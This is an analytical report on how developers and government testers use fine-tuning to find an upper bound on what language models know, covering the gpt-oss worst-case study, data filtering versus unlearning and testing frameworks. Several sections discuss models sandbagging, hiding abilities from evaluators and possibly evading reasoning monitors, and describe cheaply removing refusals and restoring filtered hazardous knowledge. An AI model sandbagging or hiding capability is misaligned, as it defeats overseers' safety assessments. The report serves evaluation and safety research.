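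Tokens are only a rough measure of that budget. An adversary also has to find or write the text, pay for computing, and know how to run the training. Any one of these can become easier at any time, for instance when somebody publishes a good dataset. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* lists help with removing safeguards from downloadable biological models among the ways language models add to the risk. Such help would reduce the skill an adversary needs.

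### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to determine whether an adversary could fine-tune the model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, according to the model card. In biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker who has an open-weight model but could not afford to build a comparable one from scratch. The attacker has technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used further reinforcement learning to bring the model's refusals close to zero and raise its performance in biology and cybersecurity. For biology they trained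 it with a web browser and specialist data, and for cybersecurity they used 264 competition challenges.

The researchers reserved the hardest cybersecurity challenges, written for professionals, for testing and used a third set of challenges to decide when to stop training. For biology, they wrote a new test, TroubleshootingBench, covering 52 laboratory procedures that experts had used themselves and that could not be found online.

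The main comparison was with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below High. The other three models were DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all of which anyone could already download. These are the results for the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology:

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge, multiple-choice | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
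| Finding errors in protocols (ProtocolQA) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers | Lower | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| TroubleshootingBench | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing |

In cybersecurity, every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3. On simulated networks that required a long chain of steps, no model succeeded without hints.

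Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what people could already do with open models. They had not fine-tuned the rival models or given them the same tools, so the comparison understates what an adversary could get from those models. That strengthens the conclusion, since a fairer comparison would have reduced gpt-oss's lead. But they warn that a long series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each adds little.

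The claim that gpt-oss stayed below High depends much more on o3. METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. On TroubleshootingBench, which came later, o3 also scored below the experts. METR asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but not how close either model was to the threshold.

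METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. One was to train on material more like ProtocolQA. OpenAI did so, but the model still scored below the experts on that test.

### What the gpt-oss scores bound

The biology scores rose for several reasons. On the test with long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training it passed the expert baseline of about 20%, but much of that rise could have come from knowledge it already had. On other questions the model may have found the answer online, so the fact was never in its weights. It may also have learned some facts from the specialist data. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals and to the browser, so learning new facts probably contributed less, but they did not measure its effect separately.

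The final scores therefore estimate what an adversary with this budget could achieve. They are not an upper bound on stored knowledge, because the model could have either remembered a correct answer or looked it up. To estimate stored knowledge, a tester would have to fine-tune the model on questions about other facts and test it without the browser.

The study has gaps even as a bound on adversaries. The researchers describe their training data as fairly small and their tools as simple. METR adds that the study did not cover better-resourced actors, such as a biotechnology company that might retrain the model heavily for legitimate work and then publish the result, which others could build on. The study also did no large-scale training on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed before pretraining. Wallace and colleagues say such training might have raised the scores further.

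The researchers tried supervised fine-tuning only in cybersecurity. They trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a forerunner of o3, and also on versions that gpt-oss had reworded to suit it better. Both approaches were minimally effective, and none of the alternatives to reinforcement learning added more than four percentage points.

This is weak evidence against supervised fine-tuning as a way to find hidden knowledge. Fine-tuning can only bring out ability that the model is failing to show, and gpt-oss never refused these challenges. It had also been trained extensively on similar tasks, and reinforcement learning improved its score only slightly as well. Most of its failures came from poor time management, clumsy tool use and giving up too early, none of which would be a problem in a test of factual recall.

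Repeated attempts raised the cybersecurity score more reliably. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. So the cost of using a model can matter as well as the cost of training it, though hundreds of failed attempts would be hard to hide on a monitored system.

### Models that never read the material

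Before pretraining gpt-oss, OpenAI removed hazardous documents and also cut several biology datasets by about half. To see whether the cut mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. After the same anti-refusal training, the two models did about equally well in biology. The researchers suggest that an adversary might not gain much quickly by adding biology text. However, a model trained on half of a dataset may learn most of what it would from the whole, so the result doesn't show what happens when the text is missing altogether.

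Other researchers have removed whole subjects and then tried to train them back in. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their stronger filter dropped any document containing several terms from a list related to hazardous biology, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. They also trained an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered data. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but performed at chance on WMDP's biology questions when the researchers scored each answer separately instead of showing all four options.

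O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about the missing subject. They report that the models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens, which was the most they tried and more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining resisted. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, interpret the same figure as roughly the point where the lost performance returned, and estimate that reaching that point would cost less than $100 in computing.

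According to both papers, computing is not the main obstacle at this size. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to get, and note that making WMDP and its accompanying datasets cost more than $200,000. That material was fairly harmless, and truly hazardous material could be harder to assemble. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made collection of text for their experiment, so the figure of 300 million tokens does not reflect the work of collecting it.

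Filtering also did not stop the filtered models from using information in the prompt. They answered well when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a summary of the relevant research paper with each question. A browser could also supply many of the missing facts, which is another reason not to treat the gpt-oss scores as a measure of what the weights contained.

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove documents with harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained a medium-sized model from scratch. Its score on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the share of the score above chance that disappeared was

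(33.7 − 30.8)/(33.7 − 25) = 33%

By the guessing formula, filtering reduced the share of answers the model knew from about 12% to about 8%. The unfiltered model knew so little that the result is a poor guide to larger models. Chen and colleagues left for future work the question of how much fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge. They also did not compare filtering with later safeguards.

### Filtering compared with unlearning

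Two studies of harmless subjects measured more directly how much harder it is to undo filtering than unlearning. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a small model on English Wikipedia without its biology articles. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights, dropping whole documents in some runs and only the medical words and phrases in others. Both studies compared filtering with RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activity on the unwanted subject.

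Each team fine-tuned its models on the missing subject until they predicted text about it as well as an ordinary model did. The table shows how much more training this took when the subject had been filtered out than when a safeguard had been added later.

| Study | What the filter removed | Later safeguard | How many times more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Documents on hazardous biology | Circuit-breaking | Over 10 |
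| Shilov and colleagues | Biology articles | RMU | 6.5 |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology and related sciences | RMU | 7 |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical documents | RMU | 1.5 |
| Rathi and Radford | Only the medical words and phrases | RMU | 13 |

The range is wide, probably in large part because some filters are more thorough than others. A document filter misses medical phrases in texts mainly about something else, and a model can learn from those. When Rathi and Radford removed only the medical words from the training data, their largest model predicted medical text about as badly as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The fraction was about 1/30 when they removed whole documents.

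Shilov and colleagues also tested an alternative to filtering, in which training stores what the model learns from the unwanted text in a reserved set of weights, which the developer then deletes. Restoring the model's biology knowledge afterward took 92 million tokens, the same as after their stricter filter and about seven times the 13 million needed after RMU. So a model can be pretrained on a subject and still be about as hard to retrain as one that never saw it.

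### The cost of restoring a protein model

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied how the effort needed to recover a filtered ability changes with model size. They used protein language models, which learn to predict hidden parts of amino-acid sequences as other language models learn to predict words. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the training entries. For each filtered model, they trained an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data, and they counted an ability as recovered when the filtered model performed as well as the unfiltered one.

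Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The damage grew with size, because the unfiltered models improved faster as they got larger. Training on the missing proteins then brought the ability back:

| Weights | Computing needed to recover viral sequence prediction |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Less than 0.04 exaFLOPs |
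| 150 million | 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs |
| 650 million | 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs |
| 3 billion | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs |

(An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.) To convert this to money, the researchers assumed that a leading AI chip costs $4 an hour and runs at 34% of its top speed, which works out at about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. For the most expensive case,

(24 × 10¹⁸)/(3.4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 71,000 seconds

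or about 20 hours, which comes to $79. Recovery took at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in pretraining. The recovery also seems to have been thorough, because the restored 3-billion-weight model and its twin responded almost identically to further training on a related task.

The researchers suggest the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If the number of tokens stayed the same, a model a hundred times larger would cost about a hundred times as much to restore, or just under $8,000. That would deter a casual user but not the attacker in the gpt-oss study. The estimate is a long extrapolation from models that the researchers trained only once each. It also leaves out the cost of finding the data, which is low for proteins because most sequences are public.

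The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. These results weaken that justification for protein models. The study did not compare filtering with safeguards added after pretraining, so filtering may still be the best available protection for such models.

### Telling missing knowledge from hidden knowledge

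Deeb and Roger couldn't tell how quickly a model that lacked the facts would learn them. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a filtered model, which had never been trained on the biology articles. It needed 85 million tokens to catch up, compared with 13 million for the unlearned model, so RMU must have left much of the biology in place.

How quickly a model improves during fine-tuning is also informative. Rathi and Radford's unlearned model started out much worse at medical text than their filtered models, but it improved steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models improved gradually. We would expect this if fine-tuning removes a single obstacle in the unlearned model but has to teach the filtered models the subject.

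O'Brien and colleagues ran an even clearer test by fine-tuning their models on Wikipedia text that had nothing to do with hazardous biology. Circuit-breaking quickly stopped working, and the knowledge it had hidden came back. The filtered models' scores did not change. Unrelated text can't teach the missing facts, so a model that recovers after training on it must already have stored them. A tester can run this check without hazardous training data, but a model that fails to improve may still have the knowledge, suppressed in a way that this training doesn't undo.

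### When the cost is misleading

No fixed amount of training separates hidden knowledge from missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford's largest model needed only 1.5 times as much training after document filtering as after unlearning, and the choice of training settings could easily account for a difference that small.

The amount of later training needed also depends on model size, but the studies disagree about how. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger share. Part of the disagreement may arise because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, which makes any later training a smaller share of the total.

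Quick gains from fine-tuning may also mean that the filter did not work. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that fine-tuning quickly restored some of the knowledge that developers had excluded from biological models. It also reports that a simple classifier could sometimes find relevant information in a model's internal activity before any fine-tuning, so some of what looked like fast learning may have been recovery of knowledge the model already had. Developers can't always tell how well a filter works by testing it on sample documents. Chen and colleagues added a second classifier that had done best on such samples, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on WMDP than one trained without any filter.

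A model can also work out some missing answers from related knowledge. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered protein model to predict the effects of mutations, using only non-viral proteins. Its predictions for viral proteins, which share many patterns with non-viral ones, improved enough to close 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model improved as well and stayed ahead. The amount of fine-tuning needed to teach facts is easier to interpret when the facts are independent.

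Fine-tuning can also raise multiple-choice scores without teaching the model any facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, while their unfiltered model barely reached 50%. A model that learned this habit in fine-tuning could therefore gain about 21 points over blind guessing without learning any biology. When they trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about the hazardous subject, the models' scores often rose. False documents should not teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the models had learned to exploit patterns in the questions. To reduce the problem, they removed every question that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

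If knowledge takes a lot of fine-tuning to recover, that does not prove the model lacked it, because most of the knowledge in a circuit-broken model can remain hidden even after fine-tuning.

The best safeguard against these mistakes is to give the same fine-tuning to a twin of the model that was pretrained on filtered data, but few testers will have one, because making it means repeating pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered models, but these have only 6.9 billion parameters and had limited training, so they may learn more slowly than a leading model would. A leading model that learned new facts faster than the filtered one could then appear to have known them already.

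## How developers and government testers use fine-tuning

When developers and governments write about bringing out a model's full ability, they seldom mean training it on questions like those in the test. More often they mean taking a version that does not refuse, giving it tools and prompting it carefully. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss is the best-documented exception. The company was about to publish the model's weights, which would allow anyone to fine-tune it.

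### Removing refusals and training for the test

Developers and government testers can use fine-tuning either to make a helpful-only model or to train a model for a particular test, which makes their documents easy to misread. To make a helpful-only model, the developer leaves out the training that teaches refusals, or trains the refusals away afterwards. The training examples can come from almost any subject, and the finished model can be used in every later test. To train for a particular test, the tester needs questions from the same pool as the test questions, with expert-checked answers, and has to repeat the work for each test.

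Training against refusals and training on a checked answer key also correct different failures. Suppose a model confidently picks the wrong letter on a question about a hazardous subject. Someone looking only for refusals would count this as a success because the model answered. Training on the answer key would correct the error. Taylor and colleagues warn that training aimed only at explicit refusals could even create hidden underperformance. A model that learns to always answer, but not to answer well, can still give poor answers.

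Some testers also work with a version in between. OpenAI protects its products with the model's own refusals and with separate programs, called classifiers, that screen for dangerous biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's flagship with the biological classifiers switched off, with neither kind of protection (the "railfree" version), and with full production safeguards. Fine-tuning on related questions would add a fourth version:

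| Version | What the tester has removed | What can still lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Nothing | Classifiers, refusals and everything below |
| Classifiers off | Screening programs | Refusals and everything below |
| Helpful-only or railfree | Screening programs and refusals | Unfamiliar format, poor recall, sandbagging |
| Helpful-only, then fine-tuned on related questions | Usually the format problem and sandbagging too | Poor recall, bad demonstrations, facts hidden one at a time |

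Test results can depend on which version of a model the tester has. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the classifiers off rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Anyone using that version to measure ability would have seen the score drop sharply within days, although the refusals don't show whether the model's knowledge had changed.

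### What the developers' frameworks require

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), people testing a model for dangerous capabilities try to approximate everything that the relevant adversary could extract from it. They use the model's most capable settings, the best available software for running it as an agent, and a version that almost never refuses. They are also supposed to match the adversary's access, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights.

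OpenAI's framework does not call for fine-tuning on test questions when the model will stay on OpenAI's servers. That could change if the model sandbags, or holds back on tests. OpenAI lists sandbagging among its "Research Categories", which are abilities it studies but does not yet track as direct sources of severe harm. It suggests either finding an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or using a conservative upper bound on what the model would score without it. Fine-tuning could serve either purpose, but OpenAI does not name a method.

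For ordinary tests, OpenAI calls the result of any single round of elicitation a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. It also sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. If a model stays below them, an internal advisory group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. This uses a lower bound to support a claim that requires an upper bound. The model in the earlier example scored 45% by default and 70% after fine-tuning. With an indicative threshold of 60%, the group could end the inquiry based on the default score, even though the model exceeds the threshold after fine-tuning.

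OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty into account, and the advisory group can ask for deeper studies, so a low automated score isn't necessarily final. Under the framework, deciding to release a model's weights or let customers fine-tune it is also a reason to reassess it. But if a model was already assessed as below the "High" threshold, OpenAI doesn't ordinarily expect fine-tuned versions to need further safeguards unless it has reason to suspect a large gain in capability. That is reasonable if the original model lacked the knowledge, since teaching facts takes a lot of training, but less safe if the model was hiding it, because a little commercial fine-tuning might bring it out.

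OpenAI is replacing the framework, which dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the rewrite was under way. The company was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A developer needs an upper bound on a model's capability only to conclude that the model has not reached a threshold, so a finding like this one doesn't require it.

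Google DeepMind relies more on a safety margin. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company runs "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds intended to flag a dangerous level before the model reaches it. Testers try to give the model suitable agent software, extra computing while it answers, and "other augmentations", which could include fine-tuning, although the account of testing does not name it. The framework lists fine-tuning among its safeguards, as a way to make a model behave safely.

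The company acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into eliciting a capability than it puts into testing for one, and it concludes that tests should be conservative. A margin is sensible only if it is wide enough. In the earlier example, fine-tuning raised the score by 25 points, so an alert threshold 10 points below the dangerous level would not have allowed for that much hidden knowledge. Fine-tuning would have measured it. The margin also has to allow for progress between assessments, which leaves less of it to cover poor elicitation.

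Google DeepMind also treats the risk from a model as acceptable if the model reaches none of its capability levels, because such a model should lack the necessary abilities. This reasoning holds only if the tests would have detected those abilities. The framework has a separate level for models that might evade basic oversight. Reaching that level leads to an assessment of misalignment risk, but the framework specifies no change in how testers measure knowledge of biology.

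The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 has no elicitation procedure in its main sections, so it neither requires fine-tuning nor rules it out. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it promises to publish a risk report every three to six months with its evaluations, other evidence and reasoning.

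An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model with its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were far enough below the next threshold. When Anthropic upgraded a model's safeguards, it also had to run a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need even stronger ones. Both rules depended on showing that the model lacked a capability. Under the new policy, Anthropic can argue that the remaining risk is low even if the model has the capability, in which case evidence about safeguards and security matters as well as test scores.

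Fine-tuning would still be useful for that argument, because Anthropic takes the threat of modified weights seriously. For models that could help a well-funded team create novel biological or chemical weapons, it recommends that the industry make it unlikely that such a team would cause a catastrophe using stolen or modified weights. Fine-tuning a model is the natural way to estimate what someone could do by modifying its weights. Anthropic also wants outside reviewers who understand how evaluations can mislead, and such a reviewer could ask for the model's score after fine-tuning.

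The frameworks describe what the companies intend to do, and the companies may do more or less in practice. The post *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* says that only OpenAI has committed to testing task-specific versions, and finds limited evidence that it has done so. In the comments, one reader objects that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet when the model is released, partly because people keep improving the software around it. Another commenter agrees but points out that companies sometimes have versions specialised for one field and don't seem to test those either.

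### Biology and chemistry tests in autumn 2026

OpenAI has since published tests of what looks like such a version in its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). The company assessed the model for useful work in medicinal chemistry, genomics and other life sciences. It also ran eight tests of risky biological and chemical ability, including one of hazardous knowledge and the TroubleshootingBench test from the gpt-oss study. This partly answers the complaint about untested specialist models. But a company that specialises a model for scientists chooses the training to suit those customers, while a tester looking for an upper bound would train the model for the test itself.

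SecureBio reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored high on SecureBio's biology benchmarks, with mixed gains and losses compared with earlier models and no distinct jump. When a model already scores well without refusals, task-specific fine-tuning can raise its score less. The remaining use of fine-tuning is to check whether the model is performing below its ability on particular questions.

Some of the newer tests would also be hard to train for. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate biology evaluations for its "High" level, which covers a model that helps novices with known threats, and its "Critical" level, which covers a model that helps experts with new threats or completes the work itself. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several exploratory tests. In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an unpublished experiment and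 estimates how likely the experiment is to support a hypothesis. In EUREKA-Bench, it devises new prediction methods for computational biology. A third test measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out.

A fine-tuned upper bound is most practical for large sets of factual questions, and Bio-Probe and EUREKA-Bench test research ability instead. Bio-Probe draws on only 21 experimental results, from seven academics. If a tester used 14 for training, 7 would be left for the test, far too few to measure a change of a few points. EUREKA-Bench grades a method's novelty as well as its accuracy, so no answer key can contain all the good answers. A developer might still fine-tune a model for these tests, but the results would estimate how well a better-trained model could do research and give little information about what the original model knew.

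### What governments do and recommend

The UK's AI Security Institute has listed fine-tuning among its methods since its first year. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a post from that period, says the institute uses additional training for specific tasks, such as training on questions and answers from the field it is testing. The institute keeps these tasks separate from those in the test. This is very close to the practice described here, although the institute did not claim to find a model's maximum capability and said it had a long way to go before it could match what a well-motivated actor might achieve.

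The public summary of the AI Security Institute's 2025 protocol for elicitation experiments lists tools, agent software, prompts that encourage planning, choosing the best of several answers, and groups of models that criticise each other. The institute says such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. Fine-tuning is not on the list, but the list consists of examples, so this does not show that the institute has given up the method.

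The protocol explains why different risks call for different elicitation. Malicious actors vary in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources, and the institute uses elicitation experiments to estimate what each kind could achieve. This reasoning would exclude fine-tuning from tests concerned with people who can only write prompts and require it in tests concerned with people able to train a model, which may be more useful than a general rule.

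In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues, most of them from the institute, made a firmer recommendation. They advised developers, who always have the weights, to train models on the tested task in the short term to remove any sandbagging. In the auditing game, this was the only method that reliably restored the hidden abilities. The advice does not commit the institute to fine-tuning every model it tests, and they also called for more research to make sure the method works.

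The institute's published work on leading models also covers more than hazardous knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes its evaluations of the model's alignment and of how easily monitors can spot misbehaviour. Training a model on the tested task can defeat the purpose of such evaluations. If a tester wants to know whether a model chooses to deceive people, training it to be honest on similar examples changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure.

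The early post also describes the institute's memorandum of understanding with its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the start of joint testing. Joint testing might spread methods such as fine-tuning, but it is not evidence that American testers have adopted them.

European and Californian rules now affect how developers present their testing. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The new framework applies parts of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says remains the foundation of its approach. The older document's sentence about released weights is therefore still the relevant source on when OpenAI fine-tunes a model for a test.

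### Access for outside testers

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) finds that outside testers have mostly accessed models through external interfaces before release. To fine-tune a model, a tester needs the weights, an interface through which the developer runs the training, or permission to work inside the company.

A table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) shows how much such access varied in July 2025:

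| Company | Deep access available to researchers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI | Published weights of their leading models |
| Google DeepMind | Published weights of Gemma 3, a lesser model |
| xAI | Published weights of Grok-1, a lesser model |
| OpenAI | A public interface for fine-tuning by reinforcement learning |
| Anthropic | Employee-level access for one researcher, Ryan Greenblatt |

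Greenblatt, who led the password-lock experiments, could in principle do far more from inside Anthropic than an ordinary outside tester could, but one researcher's access doesn't amount to a testing programme. Access to a weaker model's weights is a poor substitute for access to the leading model's. OpenAI's interface is closer to what a tester needs, but it trains models by rewarding their answers, not by showing them demonstrations. That difference could matter if a model were trying to hide something. Jang and colleagues built models that resisted reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning quickly overcame that resistance.

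A developer can offer fine-tuning without handing over the weights. The tester sends a file of training questions, the developer runs the training, and the tester then questions the resulting model through an interface. Because the developer can see the questions, the tester may prefer not to send them if they contain sensitive information or if the tester worries that the developer will later train on them. For the developer, an outsider with deep access could leak trade secrets, and supporting outsiders takes staff time. Dividing up responsibilities, appointing a single contact and using technical controls can reduce both problems.

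Some companies have started to give outside evaluators access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and sets out plans for a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months there. They will check whether models try to undermine their own alignment or that of their successors, both during training and when OpenAI uses the models internally.

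Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. This dispute matters less for knowledge tests than what OpenAI's assessors are there to study, which is alignment, safeguards and monitoring. A secure room inside the company would also suit fine-tuning a model on hazardous questions, but the pilots were not announced for that purpose.

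Outsiders can influence fine-tuning without doing it themselves. When METR reviewed the gpt-oss study, seven of its 17 recommendations concerned elicitation. METR reports that OpenAI ran further fine-tuning experiments in response to its advice and that of other reviewers. OpenAI calls this arrangement a methodology review. It suits experiments that need a lot of computing power or specialised equipment, because the reviewer does not have to repeat them, but the reviewer has to rely on the developer for the results.

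### Time, cost and hazardous answers

SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. New launch versions arrived on 6 November, a week before the final report, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. A tester could fine-tune a model within that schedule if the training questions and software were ready, but writing and checking several hundred new questions would be much harder. If an update during testing changes the weights, a fine-tuned score from the earlier version no longer applies to the released model.

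Late access makes this worse. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside testers often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. With access to an earlier version, they could at least choose the training method in advance and then repeat only the last training run on the finished model.

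The UK institute's early post describes a tiered system to handle tight schedules. The first tier is automated testing, which takes a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If a result is concerning or surprising, a second tier of testing uses elicitation tailored to the model and takes another one to two weeks. The deepest studies can take several weeks. Fine-tuning for a particular test would fit most naturally in the second tier.

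That order saves effort on weak models, but a sandbagging model could exploit it by scoring low enough on the quick automated tests to avoid the fine-tuning that might expose it. The institute lists false negatives in these tests as an open question. One remedy would be to fine-tune a random selection of the models that pass the first tier, or every model that scores lower than expected from its general ability.

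Computing costs are a minor obstacle for a short knowledge test. Suppose a tester trains a model with a trillion weights on 300 questions of 200 tokens each, makes five passes, and repeats the whole run at six learning rates. That is 1.8 million tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the total is

6 × 10¹² × 1.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations

or 11 exaFLOPs. At the price and speed that Maiwald and colleagues assumed for their protein models, this would cost about $35. The real bill would be higher, since a model of that size has to run on many chips at once, and engineers have to set up the training. But even a hundred times as much would be small beside the cost of employing experts to write the questions.

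Fine-tuning also makes models harder to compare. The UK institute asks how much effort testers should put into tailoring their methods to each model, since this affects how the results compare. If one developer's model gets a week of fine-tuning and another's gets an afternoon of prompting, the first may look more dangerous only because testers worked harder on it. Publishing the default score beside the fine-tuned one, with the amount of training, would let readers compare the models more fairly.

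Task-specific fine-tuning also gives testers more hazardous material to protect. A test of truly hazardous knowledge needs a set of correct answers, and fine-tuning needs a second set. The fine-tuned model needs protecting too, because it no longer refuses and is better than the original at stating hazardous facts. A careful tester would keep it on isolated machines, record who uses it and delete it after scoring.

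Questions that only approach the hazardous material, as WMDP's do, reduce this risk, but they may also make the result less useful if the model withholds only the more dangerous facts. Harmless questions cannot fully replace hazardous ones for the same reason, as Oak's selective underperformance showed. A government tester with secure facilities is better placed to use the sensitive questions, if the developer supplies the model.

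### Whether a helpful-only model is enough

There is a good case for testing a helpful-only model without further fine-tuning when a developer keeps the weights private and sells access to a protected version. Customers can only send prompts and must get past refusals and classifiers, so testers who question the same model without those obstacles have an advantage. If neither group can elicit a fact by prompting, customers can't use it, even if the weights encode it firmly.

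Suppose a production model scores 45%, its helpful-only version scores 55%, and the helpful-only version scores 70% after fine-tuning on related questions. The developer requires extra safeguards at 60%. If the testers' prompts are at least as good as any a customer will find, customers can't get the model to score above 55%, and the developer can release it on its servers without the extra safeguards. Using the 70% score would overstate the service's danger.

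The comparison between testers and customers is the weak point, because testers work for a few weeks, while customers can keep trying for as long as the service is available and share what works. OpenAI's decision to call its results a lower bound reflects this. However, the developer of a private model can at least retest it.

Someone who steals the weights can do the same fine-tuning as the tester, so 55% is no longer a bound and 70% may be too low. Google DeepMind warns that releasing a model's weights or modifying them without authorisation could remove any safeguard built into it. It also argues that the actors who would gain most from help with biological and similar weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be able to carry out a sophisticated theft. That is a reason to worry less about theft by this group, but a more capable thief could still pass the weights on or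 publish them.

How much a developer should care about the fine-tuned score of 70% therefore depends on its security. If it judges theft very unlikely, it can base the release decision on the helpful-only score and use the fine-tuned score to help decide how well to guard the weights. The same reasoning applies if the developer sells fine-tuning, except that customers can then legitimately do some of what a thief could. Both OpenAI and the UK institute treat the launch of a fine-tuning service as a reason to test a model again.

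Sandbagging weakens the case for helpful-only testing even when the weights are secure. A model could hold back in an assessment, pass with a score of 55%, and then perform at its full 70% when helping customers. The auditing game showed that removing refusals might not reveal this.

Testers can also look for sandbagging by reading the model's reasoning, which takes less work than fine-tuning. OpenAI says it gave several outside organisations direct access to its models' reasoning, partly so that they could spot sandbagging that the answers alone might not show. Taylor and colleagues think current models may be unlikely to evade basic monitoring of this kind, though they point to growing doubts about how long that will last. The method can't be used when a model answers with a single letter and no written reasoning, as is often the case in short factual tests.

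For a closed service, a helpful-only model is therefore a reasonable basis for judging misuse by customers, as long as testers have an independent check for sandbagging. Fine-tuning on one representative set of questions would provide that check with little effort. If it raised the score by only a few points, the developer could rely more confidently on prompting for its other tests in the same field. A rise of 15 points, as in the example, would need an explanation before release, even if the developer fully trusted its security.

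### Who recommends fine-tuning and who has documented it

| Body | Document | Date | What it contains on fine-tuning | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025 | Gives it as an example of matching an adversary's access if OpenAI will release the weights | Yes, in the gpt-oss study |
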